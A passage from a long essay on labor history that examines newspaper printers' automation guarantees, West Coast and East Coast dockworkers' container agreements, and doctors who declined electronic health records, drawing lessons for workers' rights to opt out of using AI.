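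The Times printed its last issue set by Linotype on July 2, 1978, almost four years after the union agreed to automated typesetting, and retired 160 of the machines. Papers elsewhere had been converting since the 1960s, so the union's veto may have delayed the change at the Times by about a decade, though we can't know how soon it would have converted otherwise.

### How the guarantees held up

The guarantees mostly lasted. One printer whom the 1974 contract covered was still on the Times payroll in 2012, 38 years later.

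Printers at the Washington Post also signed a contract with a lifetime guarantee in 1974. APWU's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) reports that the paper had about 1,000 printers that year and about 800 after a first round of buyouts. It offered more buyouts every two or three years. When it printed its last Linotype page in October 1980, about 500 printers remained, and all had learned to cut and paste strips of film. The last printers accepted severance soon after their contract expired in late 2000.

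Those printers left gradually and by agreement, although they were choosing between a payment and a job in a disappearing trade. The Chicago Sun-Times put much more pressure on its printers. The CWA union's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling* describes an agreement that guaranteed 96 printers their full wage through 2004 unless they left, died, became permanently disabled or were fired for cause. But from January 1997, the company could transfer them to other work if it kept paying that wage.

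The company then announced that it would move 15 printers into door-to-door sales, a job it had been contracting out. It offered printers who preferred to leave a buyout of $53,104 plus contributions to health insurance. At least 15 printers, aged 50 to 74, were soon working in sales, and another 15 took the buyout. Only five moved to platemaking and engraving, where the printers' skills would have been useful. The company filled the other skilled vacancies there with younger people, mostly in their twenties.

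The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, found reasonable cause to believe that the company had discriminated against the printers because of their age. Its district director concluded that the company had intended the sales jobs to make them quit. The finding was not a court judgment, and the Commission invited both sides to negotiate a remedy. The account also comes from the printers' union. But the basic facts about the transfers are specific enough to show a weakness in the guarantee, which protected the printers' wages but let the company choose their work.

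A worker with a right to refuse AI could run into the same problem. Her employer might keep her pay unchanged and give her only work nobody else wanted. The printers could at least use a law that protects workers aged 40 and over, but a 28-year-old who declined to use AI could not. An opt-out clause should therefore probably limit transfers as well as dismissals.

### The four tests

Local 6 kept its veto through new agreements in 1965 and 1970, so the veto passed the first test for about a decade. The contracts showed no sign of trouble until 1974, but the veto seems to have lasted because the papers still needed printers. The union gave it up within months of learning that the Daily News could publish without them.

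On the second test, the printers did well as a group. They kept their jobs and won large raises while holding back the new machines. Much of the harm fell on other newspaper workers, who lost wages during the strike and sometimes lost their employers soon afterwards. A worker who refuses alone would find this harder to achieve, because she usually can't make others bear the consequences of her refusal, except by leaving her teammates with more work.

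A Linotype operator needed other people to assemble the metal lines into pages and make printing plates from them. Once the Times had moved to pasting up paper, an individual right to keep using a Linotype would have been almost worthless, because nobody could have used the metal lines. A screenwriter who works without AI depends much less on how her colleagues work. The case is therefore a better guide to jobs where everyone's work passes through a shared system than to jobs like hers.

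The veto also passed the fourth test, since the union used it to keep a computer out of the Post. The job guarantees passed too, because many printers stayed for years after the machines arrived, although printers who relied on them were using a right to be paid rather than a right to refuse.

### The printers and their craft

The workers fared much better than their craft. By 1981 the Daily News had half as many printers as when it began using the new system, and Zalph thought those who remained could have done far more work. The computer now handled typefaces and type sizes, which printers used to have to know. Zalph missed the old composing room, where everyone worked in sight of each other, but was grateful for the guarantee.

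The contract still reserved some tasks for printers, but this had become hard to enforce, as Zalph explained. In the days of hot metal, if anyone else touched the type, printers would chase them off the floor. By 1981 reporters had their own terminals. Carla Marie Rupp describes how a reporter at the Times could send a finished article into the paper's computer by pressing a few keys. Reporters weren't supposed to proofread or correct text once it was in the system, but printers couldn't see whether they did. A rule that reserves work for people who don't use AI could be equally hard to enforce, since a colleague can use a chatbot without anyone noticing.

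The guarantees also cut the union off from new members. The ITU had about 120,000 members at its peak in the late 1960s and about 45,000 in 1986, when it merged with the Communications Workers of America. Freeman calls the security that unions won for a generation of printers and dockworkers "a magnificent accomplishment", even though both occupations nearly died out. Freeman also writes that automation let newspapers publish even when most of their workers were on strike, and that the Daily News and the Post used this against the unions that remained about two decades after the 1974 contract.

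## Dockworkers and the container agreements

New York's printers kept their veto until newspapers could publish without them, but dockworkers on the Pacific coast sold most of theirs in 1960, when container shipping had barely begun. A different union, on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, resisted containers with repeated strikes. Comparing the two helps show whether workers do better by selling their consent early or by holding out. In 1966 the Pacific union also agreed to a clause that left each skilled dockworker to decide for himself whether to take a job offer, which is the closest parallel on the docks to an individual opt-out.

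Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, used to move sacks, crates and barrels in small batches and pack them into the hold by hand. A container is a large metal box that a factory can fill and a crane can lift onto a ship unopened. According to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, containers cut the longshore work on one ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

### What the Pacific union sold

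Until 1934, bosses on the Pacific coast picked their men each morning from a crowd at the pier. That year, dockworkers went on strike and won a hiring hall, which the employers and the union ran together. *The Hiring Hall* (Mills) explains that in each type of job, the hall first sent out whoever had worked the fewest hours, so men in the same job earned similar amounts. The system also gave individuals some freedom. *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* (Weir, 2012) reports that the writer Eric Hoffer could work on the docks two or three days a week and keep full benefits.

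The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) also won rules about the work itself. Longshoremen would not hoist more than 2,100 pounds at a time. Eight men were assigned to each hold, although Carlsson writes in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that in San Francisco four of them often drank coffee and played cards while the other four worked. Truck drivers had to unload their pallets onto the dock so that longshoremen could put the same goods back on pallets.

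The union gave up most of these rules in October 1960, in an agreement reproduced in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960). Employers could introduce labor-saving devices, change methods and stop paying for repeated handling. They needed only four men in the hold, plus extra men when a gang moved cargo by hand. The old weight limit still applied only to operations that had not changed since the union negotiated the limit. If the union objected to the number of men an employer assigned to a new method, the employer's number applied until the grievance process settled the dispute.

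In return, the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million it had already set aside, that made $29 million. The money paid for retirement bonuses of about $7,900 for men with 25 years' service, and for guaranteed minimum weekly pay.

The guarantee covered only "present fully registered" men, and only when new methods, rather than slow trade, had reduced their hours. If the fund ran short, everyone's payments would shrink. Employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day that a branch stopped work in breach of the agreement.

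The guarantee did not cover newer workers. In 1959, San Francisco took on about 740 "B-men", registered longshoremen who paid for the hiring hall but had no vote in the union. They got the jobs that full members (A-men) had left, mostly in the hold, where the loss of the old rules mattered most. About 60% were young Black men (Lim 2015, *Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen*). In 1963 the port removed 82 of them from its register, and they spent years trying to get their jobs back.

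Lim also finds that employers first raised output by overloading slings, cutting gangs and making men work faster, before they brought in much machinery. Union members called the bigger loads "Bridges Loads", after the union's president. The agreement banned "speed up", but defined it as an onerous workload on an individual and didn't count extra output from dropping the old rules. A gang that thought its load was too heavy generally had to keep working during the grievance process, unless safety was at stake.

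### Bridges's case for selling early

Harry Bridges thought the union would lose its work rules sooner or later and should sell them first. Weir recalls leaders telling members to act while they could still "exact a good price". Bridges and his colleagues believed that obstructing new methods would eventually lead to a showdown, which he doubted the union would win. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, gives two further reasons. Ships were losing coastal cargo to trucks and railroads, partly because loading ships cost so much, and the union feared that the government might impose worse terms if it refused to change.

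The argument resembles the example of the claims-processing firm, where the price of the clerks' consent collapsed once rivals had adopted AI. But the comparison is imperfect because the employers' association bargained for the whole coast, so a shipping line in Seattle could not easily undercut one in Los Angeles by automating first. Most ocean cargo for California also had to land somewhere nearby. Trucks competed with ships for goods moving along the coast, but much less for goods from Japan.

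Hoffer objected to the sale at any price, arguing that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited from an earlier one. More than a third of voters opposed the agreement.

The price looks low in hindsight. Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million during the agreement, so the fund gave workers roughly 15 cents for each dollar saved. But full members lost very little in those years. Trade was booming, and Keesling's figures show longshoremen on the coast worked 26.7 million hours in 1966, up from 23.8 million in 1960. The fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended, and the union paid $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time men.

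The two sides then dropped the weekly guarantee from the 1966 agreement. Employers promised $6.9 million a year for another five years, mostly to encourage older men to retire, with bonuses of $13,000. By 1970, hours had fallen to 19.7 million. The union had given up its job guarantee just before its members began to need it. Bridges later said the rapid growth of containers had caught the union off guard, so his general prediction was right but he misjudged the speed.

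The 1966 agreement passed by 6,488 votes to 3,985, and three of the four largest branches rejected it. Lim argues that the result would have been different if the coast's 2,617 B-men had been allowed to vote. About 98% of them would have had to vote no, which seems unlikely. But the B-men were the people most likely to live with the agreement's effects for decades.

### The steady-man clause

Section 9.43 of the 1966 contract let employers hire skilled equipment operators permanently, "without limit as to numbers or length of time". These "steady men" reported to the same company every day instead of waiting their turn at the hiring hall. Employers said they needed operators who knew their expensive equipment. According to Weir, union officials assured members that only a few men in each port would be involved.

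The clause allowed employers to offer these jobs but didn't require anyone to take one. A minute in ILWU Local 13's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document 2022-2028* records that in October 1966 the two sides agreed that employers could begin discussing steady jobs "with the men". Many men refused. Weir writes that among those who stayed with the hall, it became a mark of honor to say that a steady job had come up "but I turned it down".

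They were refusing permanent jobs, though, rather than machines. A man who turned down a steady job could still drive a crane or a forklift on jobs from the hiring hall. Under the same contract, a skilled man who refused work that matched his skill lost his skilled rating, so the union had agreed to something close to a mandate to use the equipment. The case provides little evidence about how workers fare when they avoid a new tool. It is much more useful for showing what happens to a shared system when an employer can make private offers to the people in it.

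The offers were attractive because a steady man got at least 173 hours' pay a month at a skilled rate. Younger members had another reason to accept. Former B-men had promised to work in the hold for five more years after becoming full members, and a steady job could let them avoid both that promise and the union's seniority list.

Suppose 100 crane operators share 300 shifts a week through the hiring hall, so each gets three. Employers then offer permanent jobs with five shifts a week. If 20 operators accept, they take 100 shifts, leaving 2.5 each for the other 80. If 40 accept, the other 60 get about 1.7 each. If 60 accept, no shifts are left for the other 40.

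The advantage of a steady job over the hall therefore grows from two shifts a week to more than three as the first 40 men accept. A man who would happily have stayed in the hall with everyone else may feel he has to leave once enough others do. He can fall behind even if the steady men are no more productive than he is, because the employer gives them more of the work. This differs from the case of the worker who misses a quota because her colleagues use AI. A firm could do the same with AI by reserving regular assignments for freelancers who agree to use it and letting the others share the rest.

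The San Francisco branch saw the danger early and, when the shipping line Matson hired 40 steady men, talked them into returning to the hall. But an arbitrator ruled that the union could only advise men against steady jobs and could not threaten or penalize them. He later decided that officers' visits to steady men, and a vote by the Los Angeles branch to "stand united" against the jobs, amounted to coercion. The rule left each man free to choose, but it also stopped the union from protecting the men who chose the hall.

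Employers had wanted 206 steady men in San Francisco and reached that number by early 1971. Steady men made up only about 7% of the branch's full members, and while trade was booming, men in the hall had plenty of work. In October 1968 the port gave 10,000 jobs to casual workers because it had run out of registered men. Work then declined, and B-men's average earnings fell from $8,700 in 1968 to $5,400 in 1970. Boyden's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* reports that by the early 1970s most men in the hall were working about three days a week while steady men worked long hours. Containers caused much of the decline, so the steady men can't account for all of it, but their guaranteed work meant that the men in the hall bore the loss.

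### The 1971–72 strike

*This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2021) says Bridges had little hope of resisting containers and wanted to save what the union could in a new contract. Members voted to strike by 9,317 to 343, according to *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!* by Imbagliazzo, who walked the picket line in Los Angeles. They stopped work for 134 days in all, interrupted from October to January by an injunction that President Nixon obtained.

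The strikers wanted a pay guarantee and control over the packing of containers. In San Francisco the main issue was steady men, and hundreds of members wore buttons reading "No 9.43". The employers had offered a wage guarantee during negotiations, but not to any branch that failed to supply the steady men they asked for.

When the injunction forced Los Angeles back to work, 350 of the port's 400 steady men refused to report to their regular companies and asked for jobs from the hall, according to Boyden. The employers shut the port until a federal judge ordered the men back. The episode suggests that many steady men preferred the old system and had taken the jobs because others were doing so. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they must also have been under heavy pressure from colleagues during a bitter dispute. Still, a man who left his steady job alone would have given up a good income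 without changing the system, while 350 leaving together had some chance of restoring hiring through the hall.

The strike won higher pensions, dental and prescription benefits, and a raise of 72 cents an hour, which a federal pay board cut to 42 cents. It also won a weekly pay guarantee of 36 hours for full members and 18 for B-men, according to *Wage Chronology* (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974). But the employers capped their contributions to the guarantee at $5.2 million a year. At the new base rate of $5 an hour, a full member with no work would have been due $9,360 a year, so the cap would have covered only about 560 such men, and the union had about 15,000 members on strike. Weir later found men receiving as little as 58% of the amount guaranteed under a 1975 version of the plan.

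Section 9.43 stayed in the contract. An arbitrator ruled in July 1972 that a company could use the same steady man for no more than 22 days a month, about as many days as an ordinary full-time employee works. Boyden considers the strike a failure, largely for this reason. Imbagliazzo remembers it as a victory because members gained some assurance of a future. They may both be right, since the union recovered some security for its members' pay but not the system that had divided work among them.

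### How the Atlantic and Gulf union held out

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represented dockworkers from Maine to Texas, made concessions slowly. In the mid-1960s the New York employers won a gradual reduction in work gangs from 20 men to 17, and in exchange guaranteed the men a minimum annual income. By 1969 the guarantee was 2,080 hours of work or pay a year, the equivalent of a full-time job.

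A delegation from the Pacific union visited New York in 1970 and found that the ILA had moved ahead on wages and pensions. The table's information on benefits comes from Imbagliazzo, and its gang sizes come from Boyden.

| Around 1970 | Pacific coast | Atlantic coast |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pension after 25 years | $235, from age 63 | $300, from age 62 |
| Paid holidays | None | 13 |
| Guaranteed work or pay | None | 2,080 hours a year in New York |
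| Men doing the same work | 12 | 18 |

By Bridges's argument, the ILWU should have got better terms for agreeing early, but a decade later the ILA, which had refused, was ahead on almost everything. ILA members did endure more strikes, and Boyden counts six during the years in which the ILWU had none. ILWU members also benefited from those strikes, because their wage settlements tended to follow the ILA's.

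The New York guarantee lasted until at least 2005, when a tax on containers was still funding payments to longshoremen who had supposedly lost work to containers, writes Levinson (2012) in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*. The source of the money probably mattered, because a tax on containers raises more as containers replace more work, whereas the 1960 Pacific fund was a fixed sum. But smaller ports could not count on the same result. Boston's longshoremen negotiated a guaranteed income in the 1970s but had not received a payment more than a year later. They went on strike over it and lost.

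The ILA also tried to keep the work of packing containers. Under rules that began in 1969, longshoremen at the pier had to pack or unpack any container holding several customers' goods if the goods came from or were going to a place within 50 miles of the port. A manufacturer could still fill a container with its own goods. Shipping lines that broke the rules owed a penalty that eventually reached $1,000 a container. Trucking and warehouse companies that packed containers inland complained that the union was taking their work.

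American labor law lets a union bargain to preserve its members' work but generally not to take over someone else's. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies this law, sided with the inland companies. In 1980 the Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that the Board should have started with the work longshoremen did before containers and asked how the rules related to it, instead of looking at who packed containers away from the docks. In 1985 the Court upheld the rules as a lawful attempt to preserve that work, even though containers had moved much of it inland.

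The victory didn't last, because in 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping lines, found that enforcing the rules discriminated unfairly between customers. A federal appeals court agreed the following year. On the Pacific coast, a similar tax on containers packed by outsiders had lasted only a few months before a judge struck it down in May 1972. Both unions had bargained for terms that imposed costs on companies outside the contract, and those companies found a law they could use to challenge them. An individual's right to refuse AI would be less exposed to this kind of challenge because it makes no demands on other firms, but a rule reserving work for people who refuse AI could be much more vulnerable.

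### Did resistance drive trade away?

If holding out sends trade elsewhere, the Pacific ports should have gained at the expense of the Atlantic ones. Levinson credits the 1960 agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports. But they are also the natural place to land goods from Asia, and trade with Asia grew enormously. New York also remains a major port. By the ports' own counts, New York and New Jersey handled the equivalent of about 8.7 million twenty-foot containers in 2024, compared with 10.3 million in Los Angeles.

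San Francisco, the older port, is a better test because it accepted the same agreement as neighboring Oakland and still lost nearly all its cargo. Oakland had invested early in container cranes and had more land and direct rail lines.

Resistance diverted ships in the short run. During the 1971 strike, Canadian dockworkers handled American cargo that then crossed the border by truck and rail. Employers also sent ships away from Los Angeles when its longshoremen resisted the early agreements, and union members in other Californian ports unloaded them without knowing why the ships had come. A port can lose business for weeks this way, but there is little evidence that its labor rules reduce its trade over decades. Work done on computers isn't tied to a location, so firms whose staff refuse AI could lose business much faster than a port.

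Holding out didn't save the jobs either. New York had more than 50,000 longshoremen in 1953, 23,000 in 1967 and fewer than 16,000 by the time Weir was writing. The Pacific coast then had fewer than 10,000 regular longshoremen. Between 1960 and 1977, the hours worked there each year fell by half, to 12 million, while cargo nearly tripled, to 56.5 million tons. Weir writes that no registered man on the Pacific coast had lost his place because of automation. Employers didn't replace those who left, and the casual workers, whom neither agreement covered, largely disappeared.

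### Automation terms today

The argument has since moved from containers to driverless cranes and vehicles. The *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), from the Pacific Maritime Association, quotes an arbitrator as saying that in 2008 the Pacific union accepted the employers' right to use automated equipment in exchange for the work of maintaining and repairing it.

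The current Pacific contract adds minimum staffing for new automated terminals. Employers must provide two remote crane operators for each console, and at least four whenever a ship is being loaded or unloaded. Once the terminal is complete, they must employ at least one mechanic for each ship-to-shore crane and one for every four automated vehicles. Four existing automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach keep their older arrangements.

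These staffing minimums apply to the job, so the employer has to replace a worker who leaves, whereas the 1960 guarantee covered named men and ended when they left. Like the Writers Guild's rules on the number of writers in production, the minimums protect people who haven't joined the occupation yet, but they don't let workers refuse to work with the machines.

The ILA still takes a harder line. Its members closed the Atlantic and Gulf ports for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. They returned to work after employers offered a raise of about 62% over six years, and the two sides settled the automation terms the following January. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but they have to settle staffing and job protections with the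 union. The agreement covering the southern ports, USMX's *SAGC District Contract 2024 2030* (2025), runs until September 30, 2030. The ILA can therefore collectively veto full automation for the length of the contract, and a dockworker who dislikes a semi-automated crane has to rely on the union to object.

### The four tests

No contract renewal since 1966 has taken away dockworkers' freedom to decline a steady job. But Section 9.43 still lets employers hire steady operators without limit, and the men who stayed with the hiring hall had no clause protecting that choice.

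They fared badly on the second test. By the time Weir was writing, those who had refused steady jobs increasingly felt that they had done "what was right and got shut out for it". Later contracts have tried to fix this. Seattle's now limits steady crane operators to 176 hours a month, and either side can ask to change the limit if steady operators' average hours differ by 5% or more from those of operators from the hall. Such a rule protects refusers by limiting what an employer can offer everyone else, an approach few discussions of AI opt-outs consider.

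The hiring hall passes the third test more easily than a Linotype would have, because it still operates and a worker can take turns without special equipment. But taking turns is worth little if most of the good work goes to people outside the rotation, so the system depends on how many others stay in it.

On the fourth test, many men used their freedom to refuse, and the Los Angeles steady men gave it up and then tried to regain it. Employers can make accepting more attractive even where a contract limits hours. In Los Angeles, steady operators of the large ship-loading cranes may work no more than 20 shifts in four weeks, but one who works five shifts in a week is paid for seven. San Francisco's terms partly prevent this by forbidding employers to pay steady men bonus hours beyond the agreed guarantee.

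## Doctors who declined electronic health records

The U.S. government used money to get doctors to adopt electronic health records, much as employers on the Pacific docks used better pay to draw men out of the hiring hall. No federal law required doctors in private practice to keep electronic records. But in 2011 Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying bonuses to doctors who used them, and in 2015 it began cutting its payments to those who didn't. In 2024, about one in 20 office-based doctors still had no electronic records.

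### Bonuses first, then cuts

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, medications and clinical notes. The HITECH Act of 2009, part of that year's economic stimulus, created bonuses for doctors who used these records. A doctor who joined the program by 2012 could collect up to $43,720 over five years, according to the *2018 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2017) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

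Besides buying a government-certified system, doctors had to show "meaningful use" of it by reaching numerical targets. The last set, which CMS published in 2015, included sending more than 60% of eligible prescriptions electronically and getting more than 10% of patients to look at their own records online. The program therefore worked much like a requirement to use the software a measured minimum amount, except that doctors could ignore it and accept lower fees.

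Doctors joined slowly at first. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2013) found that 10% of eligible professionals earned a bonus for 2011 and 31% did for 2012.

The cuts were 1% of Medicare fees in 2015, 2% in 2016, and 3% in 2017 and 2018. They came after a delay, so a doctor who missed the targets in 2014 lost 2% in 2016. AJMC's *More Than Half of Eligible Professionals Facing Penalties Under Meaningful Use Program* reports that about 28,000 people lost 2% instead of 1% in 2015 because they had also written too few electronic prescriptions.

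### What it cost to refuse

A doctor who earns $100,000 a year in Medicare fees and never adopts electronic health records would lose $1,000 in the first year of cuts, $2,000 in the second, and $3,000 in each of the next two, or $9,000 in all. CMS estimated that a certified system cost about $54,000 per doctor to buy and install, plus $10,000 a year to maintain. The table compares never adopting with adopting in 2011 and earning the full bonus.

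| 2011 to 2018 | Adopts in 2011 | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation | −$54,000 | $0 |
| Eight years' maintenance | −$80,000 | $0 |
| Bonuses | +$43,720 | $0 |
| Medicare cuts | $0 | −$9,000 |
| Total | −$90,280 | −$9,000 |

On these figures, refusing electronic records was about $81,000 cheaper than adopting them. In 2017, a doctor would have needed more than $333,000 in Medicare fees for the 3% cut to exceed the cost of maintenance alone.

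The comparison depends on the price of the system. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated the cost as low as $25,000 per doctor, plus $3,000 a year for maintenance. At those prices, adopting would have cost $5,280 after the bonus, slightly less than refusing. The table does not include what a doctor might save on filing, gain in billing, or lose in hours spent typing.

The bonus accounted for 83% of the difference the program made to this doctor's income, and the cuts accounted for 17%. An AI opt-out clause that forbids an employer to cut a refuser's pay, but lets it pay everyone else a bonus, could therefore leave most of the financial pressure in place.

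Losses varied widely. CMS's *2016 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* shows that 116,900 of the 209,000 people penalized that year, or 56%, would lose less than $1,000, though CMS called them the "vast majority." Another 61,700 stood to lose at least $5,000, which at a 2% cut implies Medicare fees of $250,000 or more.

### How many doctors paid the penalty

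CMS cut the fees of about 257,000 clinicians in 2015, 209,000 in 2016 and 171,000 in 2017, according to Health Data Management's *171K clinicians facing MU payment reductions in 2017*. The number rose to about 180,000 in 2018. These totals include dentists, optometrists, podiatrists and chiropractors as well as physicians.

Published estimates of the share of eligible professionals penalized in 2016 differ. Health Data Management's *CMS Details Penalties for EPs Who Can't Achieve MU* gives about 30%, while The DO's *Approximately 40% of meaningful use participants face penalty* (2016) gives about 40%. Becker's Hospital Review's *209,000 providers face MU payment cuts in 2016* also gives two in five, which it attributes to a calculation by Politico.

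CMS estimated that 602,100 professionals outside hospitals would be eligible in 2016, and 209,000 is about 35% of that. The 30% figure may come from a CMS statement that more than 70% of eligible professionals had earned a bonus, but some of them later missed a target and so belong in both groups. The 40% figure would be right only if about 520,000 people were eligible.

Far fewer than 35% were refusing electronic records. In 2014, the year that determined the 2016 cuts, 74% of office-based physicians already had a certified system, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Some of the other 26% had an uncertified one. Office-based physicians are not exactly the same group as the clinicians who lost money, but many of those clinicians had probably bought a system and then missed a target. The American Medical Association's president described them as clinicians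 who "cannot comply".

### Exceptions for doctors who couldn't comply

CMS granted hardship exceptions to doctors who had no adequate internet connection, had just started practicing, had trouble with a software vendor, or couldn't control the technology at their workplaces. Doctors with little direct patient contact could also apply, and anesthesiologists, pathologists and radiologists got an exception automatically. No category covered doctors who simply thought paper was better.

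In December 2015, President Obama signed a law that loosened these rules for one year. The DO reported that the law let CMS exempt, as a group, all physicians who applied for a hardship exception for 2015, and that few would therefore pay a penalty in 2017. A doctor who preferred paper may have been able to avoid the 2017 penalty by applying for an exception.

But 171,000 people still lost 3% of their Medicare fees in 2017. About a third of them, or roughly 57,000, could have avoided the loss by applying for an exemption, according to a Politico report that Healthcare Dive cites. Some experts suspected that CMS had done too little to publicize the exemption. The doctor in the example would have lost $3,000 by not applying.

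### Adoption, and how much the money caused

Electronic records were spreading before the HITECH Act. About 18% of office-based doctors used some kind of electronic record in 2001, 42% in 2008, 78% in 2013 and 95% in 2024. Adoption grew by about 3 percentage points a year before the Act, 7 points a year from 2008 to 2013, and less than 2 points a year after that. The fastest growth came before Medicare had cut anyone's fees. But new technologies often spread fastest in the middle of their adoption, so this pattern alone can't show that the bonuses caused the faster growth.

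The best causal evidence comes from hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used data from 2008 to 2015 to compare 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for bonuses for adopting electronic records with 851 that were not. The University of Michigan's summary, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), reports that adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the program and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 points a year afterwards.

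Growth sped up by 11.0 points a year in the first group and 3.2 in the second. Adler-Milstein and Jha attribute the difference, about 8 points a year, to the program. This assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without it, which is debatable because they were different kinds of hospital. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs*, and the comparison hospitals may have had less use for the technology. On the other hand, some comparison hospitals may have adopted records because the eligible hospitals that sent them patients had done so, in which case the true effect was larger than 8 points.

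The study is good evidence that large payments speed up adoption. It is much weaker evidence about penalties, because its data end in 2015, when they had barely begun. It also covers hospitals, whose first Medicare bonus averaged about $1.5 million, rather than doctors deciding for themselves.

Congress excluded mental health and substance use treatment facilities from the bonuses, TechTarget reports. Most have adopted electronic records anyway, with 68% now using them exclusively and another 25% combining them with paper, according to Hooper Lundy's *ONC Data Brief on EHR Adoption Among Substance Use and Mental Health* (2026).

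By 2024, doctors' use of electronic health records depended mainly on the size of their practice, according to ONC's final report on the subject, published in June 2026.

| Doctors in the practice, 2024 | Any electronic record | Certified record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.1% | 79.9% |
| 2–3 | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| 4–10 | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| 11–50 | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| More than 50 | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| All practices | 95% | 91% |

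Solo doctors made up about 21% of the physicians in the survey. Given the adoption rates, this implies that they were about 58% of the physicians without an electronic record.

### Pressures other than the penalty

A doctor who works for a hospital can rarely keep paper charts, because nurses, pharmacists and other doctors need to read and add to the same record. More than 99% of general acute care hospitals had a certified electronic record system by 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*. Among office doctors, 99.6% in practices owned by academic medical centers used an electronic record, compared with 92.8% in physician-led practices. Part of that gap reflects size, since small practices are usually independent. Independent practice has been declining, and a doctor who sells a practice to a hospital probably gives up the option of paper.

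Prescribing laws add to the pressure. New York has required electronic prescriptions for most drugs since 2016, with waivers for hardship, and Medicare has since begun requiring them for most controlled drugs. A doctor can meet these rules with stand-alone prescribing software and still keep paper charts, but she can no longer run the whole office on paper.

Massachusetts went further and made proficiency with electronic records a condition of a medical license from 2015. The rule was mild in practice, because doctors could satisfy it by taking a three-hour course and did not have to keep electronic records. An employer could do the same with AI by requiring everyone to learn a tool and then letting them decide whether to use it.

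The financial pressure continued after the penalties ended in 2018. Medicare replaced them with a broader system that scores doctors out of 100 and adjusts their fees two years later. In its first year, use of certified records counted for 25 points. Doctors who refused could now make up some of the lost points with good scores on quality and other measures. But it was harder for them to see how much money refusing cost them, because the fee adjustment depended on the combined score.

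The need to exchange data has put less pressure on paper practices than one might expect, partly because electronic exchange has worked less well than its supporters hoped. A paper practice would become isolated if everyone else sent records electronically. But in NCHS's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates*, only 32% of office doctors often sent patient information electronically to providers outside their organization, and 25% never did. About 47% often received outside information as a scanned document, which a paper practice can print.

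### What became of those who refused

NCHS estimates that 4.4% of office-based physicians, or about 18,000, worked at practices without electronic records in 2024. Given sampling error, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 13,000 to 23,000. This is solid evidence that some doctors still use paper, but it doesn't show how many chose it on principle and how many thought an electronic system was too expensive or not worth buying so late in their careers.

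Other doctors may have escaped the cuts by giving up Medicare patients. Some practices take no insurance and charge patients directly, which was certainly one way to avoid the cuts. At most 5.8% of office doctors could have done this, since ONC's analysis of the survey found that only that share accepted neither Medicare nor Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Some of those doctors still took private insurance, and doctors leave public programs for many reasons, such as low fees, so we can't tell from these figures how many moved to a cash practice because of electronic records.

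Retirement was a third option, but the penalty gave most independent doctors little reason to choose it. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example planned to retire at the end of 2017. Buying a system in 2015 would have cost her $84,000 over three years, while the cuts would have cost her $6,000. She could have kept her paper charts and worked until her planned retirement date. A doctor whose hospital required electronic records didn't have that option, so if the records drove doctors into early retirement, this was probably more common among employees.

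Retirement can also raise the adoption rate without any doctor changing their mind. If 80 of 100 doctors use electronic records and half of the other 20 retire, adoption rises from 80% to 89%. Some of the growth since 2013 may have happened this way, as older doctors left and younger ones who had trained on computers arrived.

### The four tests

Doctors were free to keep paper charts because Congress never required them to switch, so there was no clause that could come up for renewal. In that sense the freedom survived, and CMS still called the program "voluntary" in 2015, the year it began cutting fees. The first test therefore misses what happened to doctors who refused, whose position steadily worsened while their legal freedom stayed the same.

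Congress intended doctors who declined electronic health records to lose money. How much they lost depended on how much they relied on Medicare. A pediatrician with few or no Medicare patients might have lost nothing, while 5,700 people stood to lose $10,000 or more in 2016 alone.

Fifteen years after the HITECH Act, a doctor who owned a small office could still work on paper, but one who worked for a hospital could not. A solo doctor controls her own records, schedule and staff. Few workers whose employers are adopting AI have anything like that control, although freelancers may come close.

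The results of the fourth test are mixed. Some doctors were still refusing electronic records in 2024, but in the same survey, 19.7% of office doctors, or about 82,000, were dissatisfied with their system, more than four times as many as had none. Dissatisfied doctors didn't necessarily want paper back, and 67% were satisfied. Still, the level of dissatisfaction suggests that contentment was not the only reason so few doctors refused.

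### AI note-taking

Doctors now face a similar choice about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. These scribes have spread quickly. *Beyond human ears* describes one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months.

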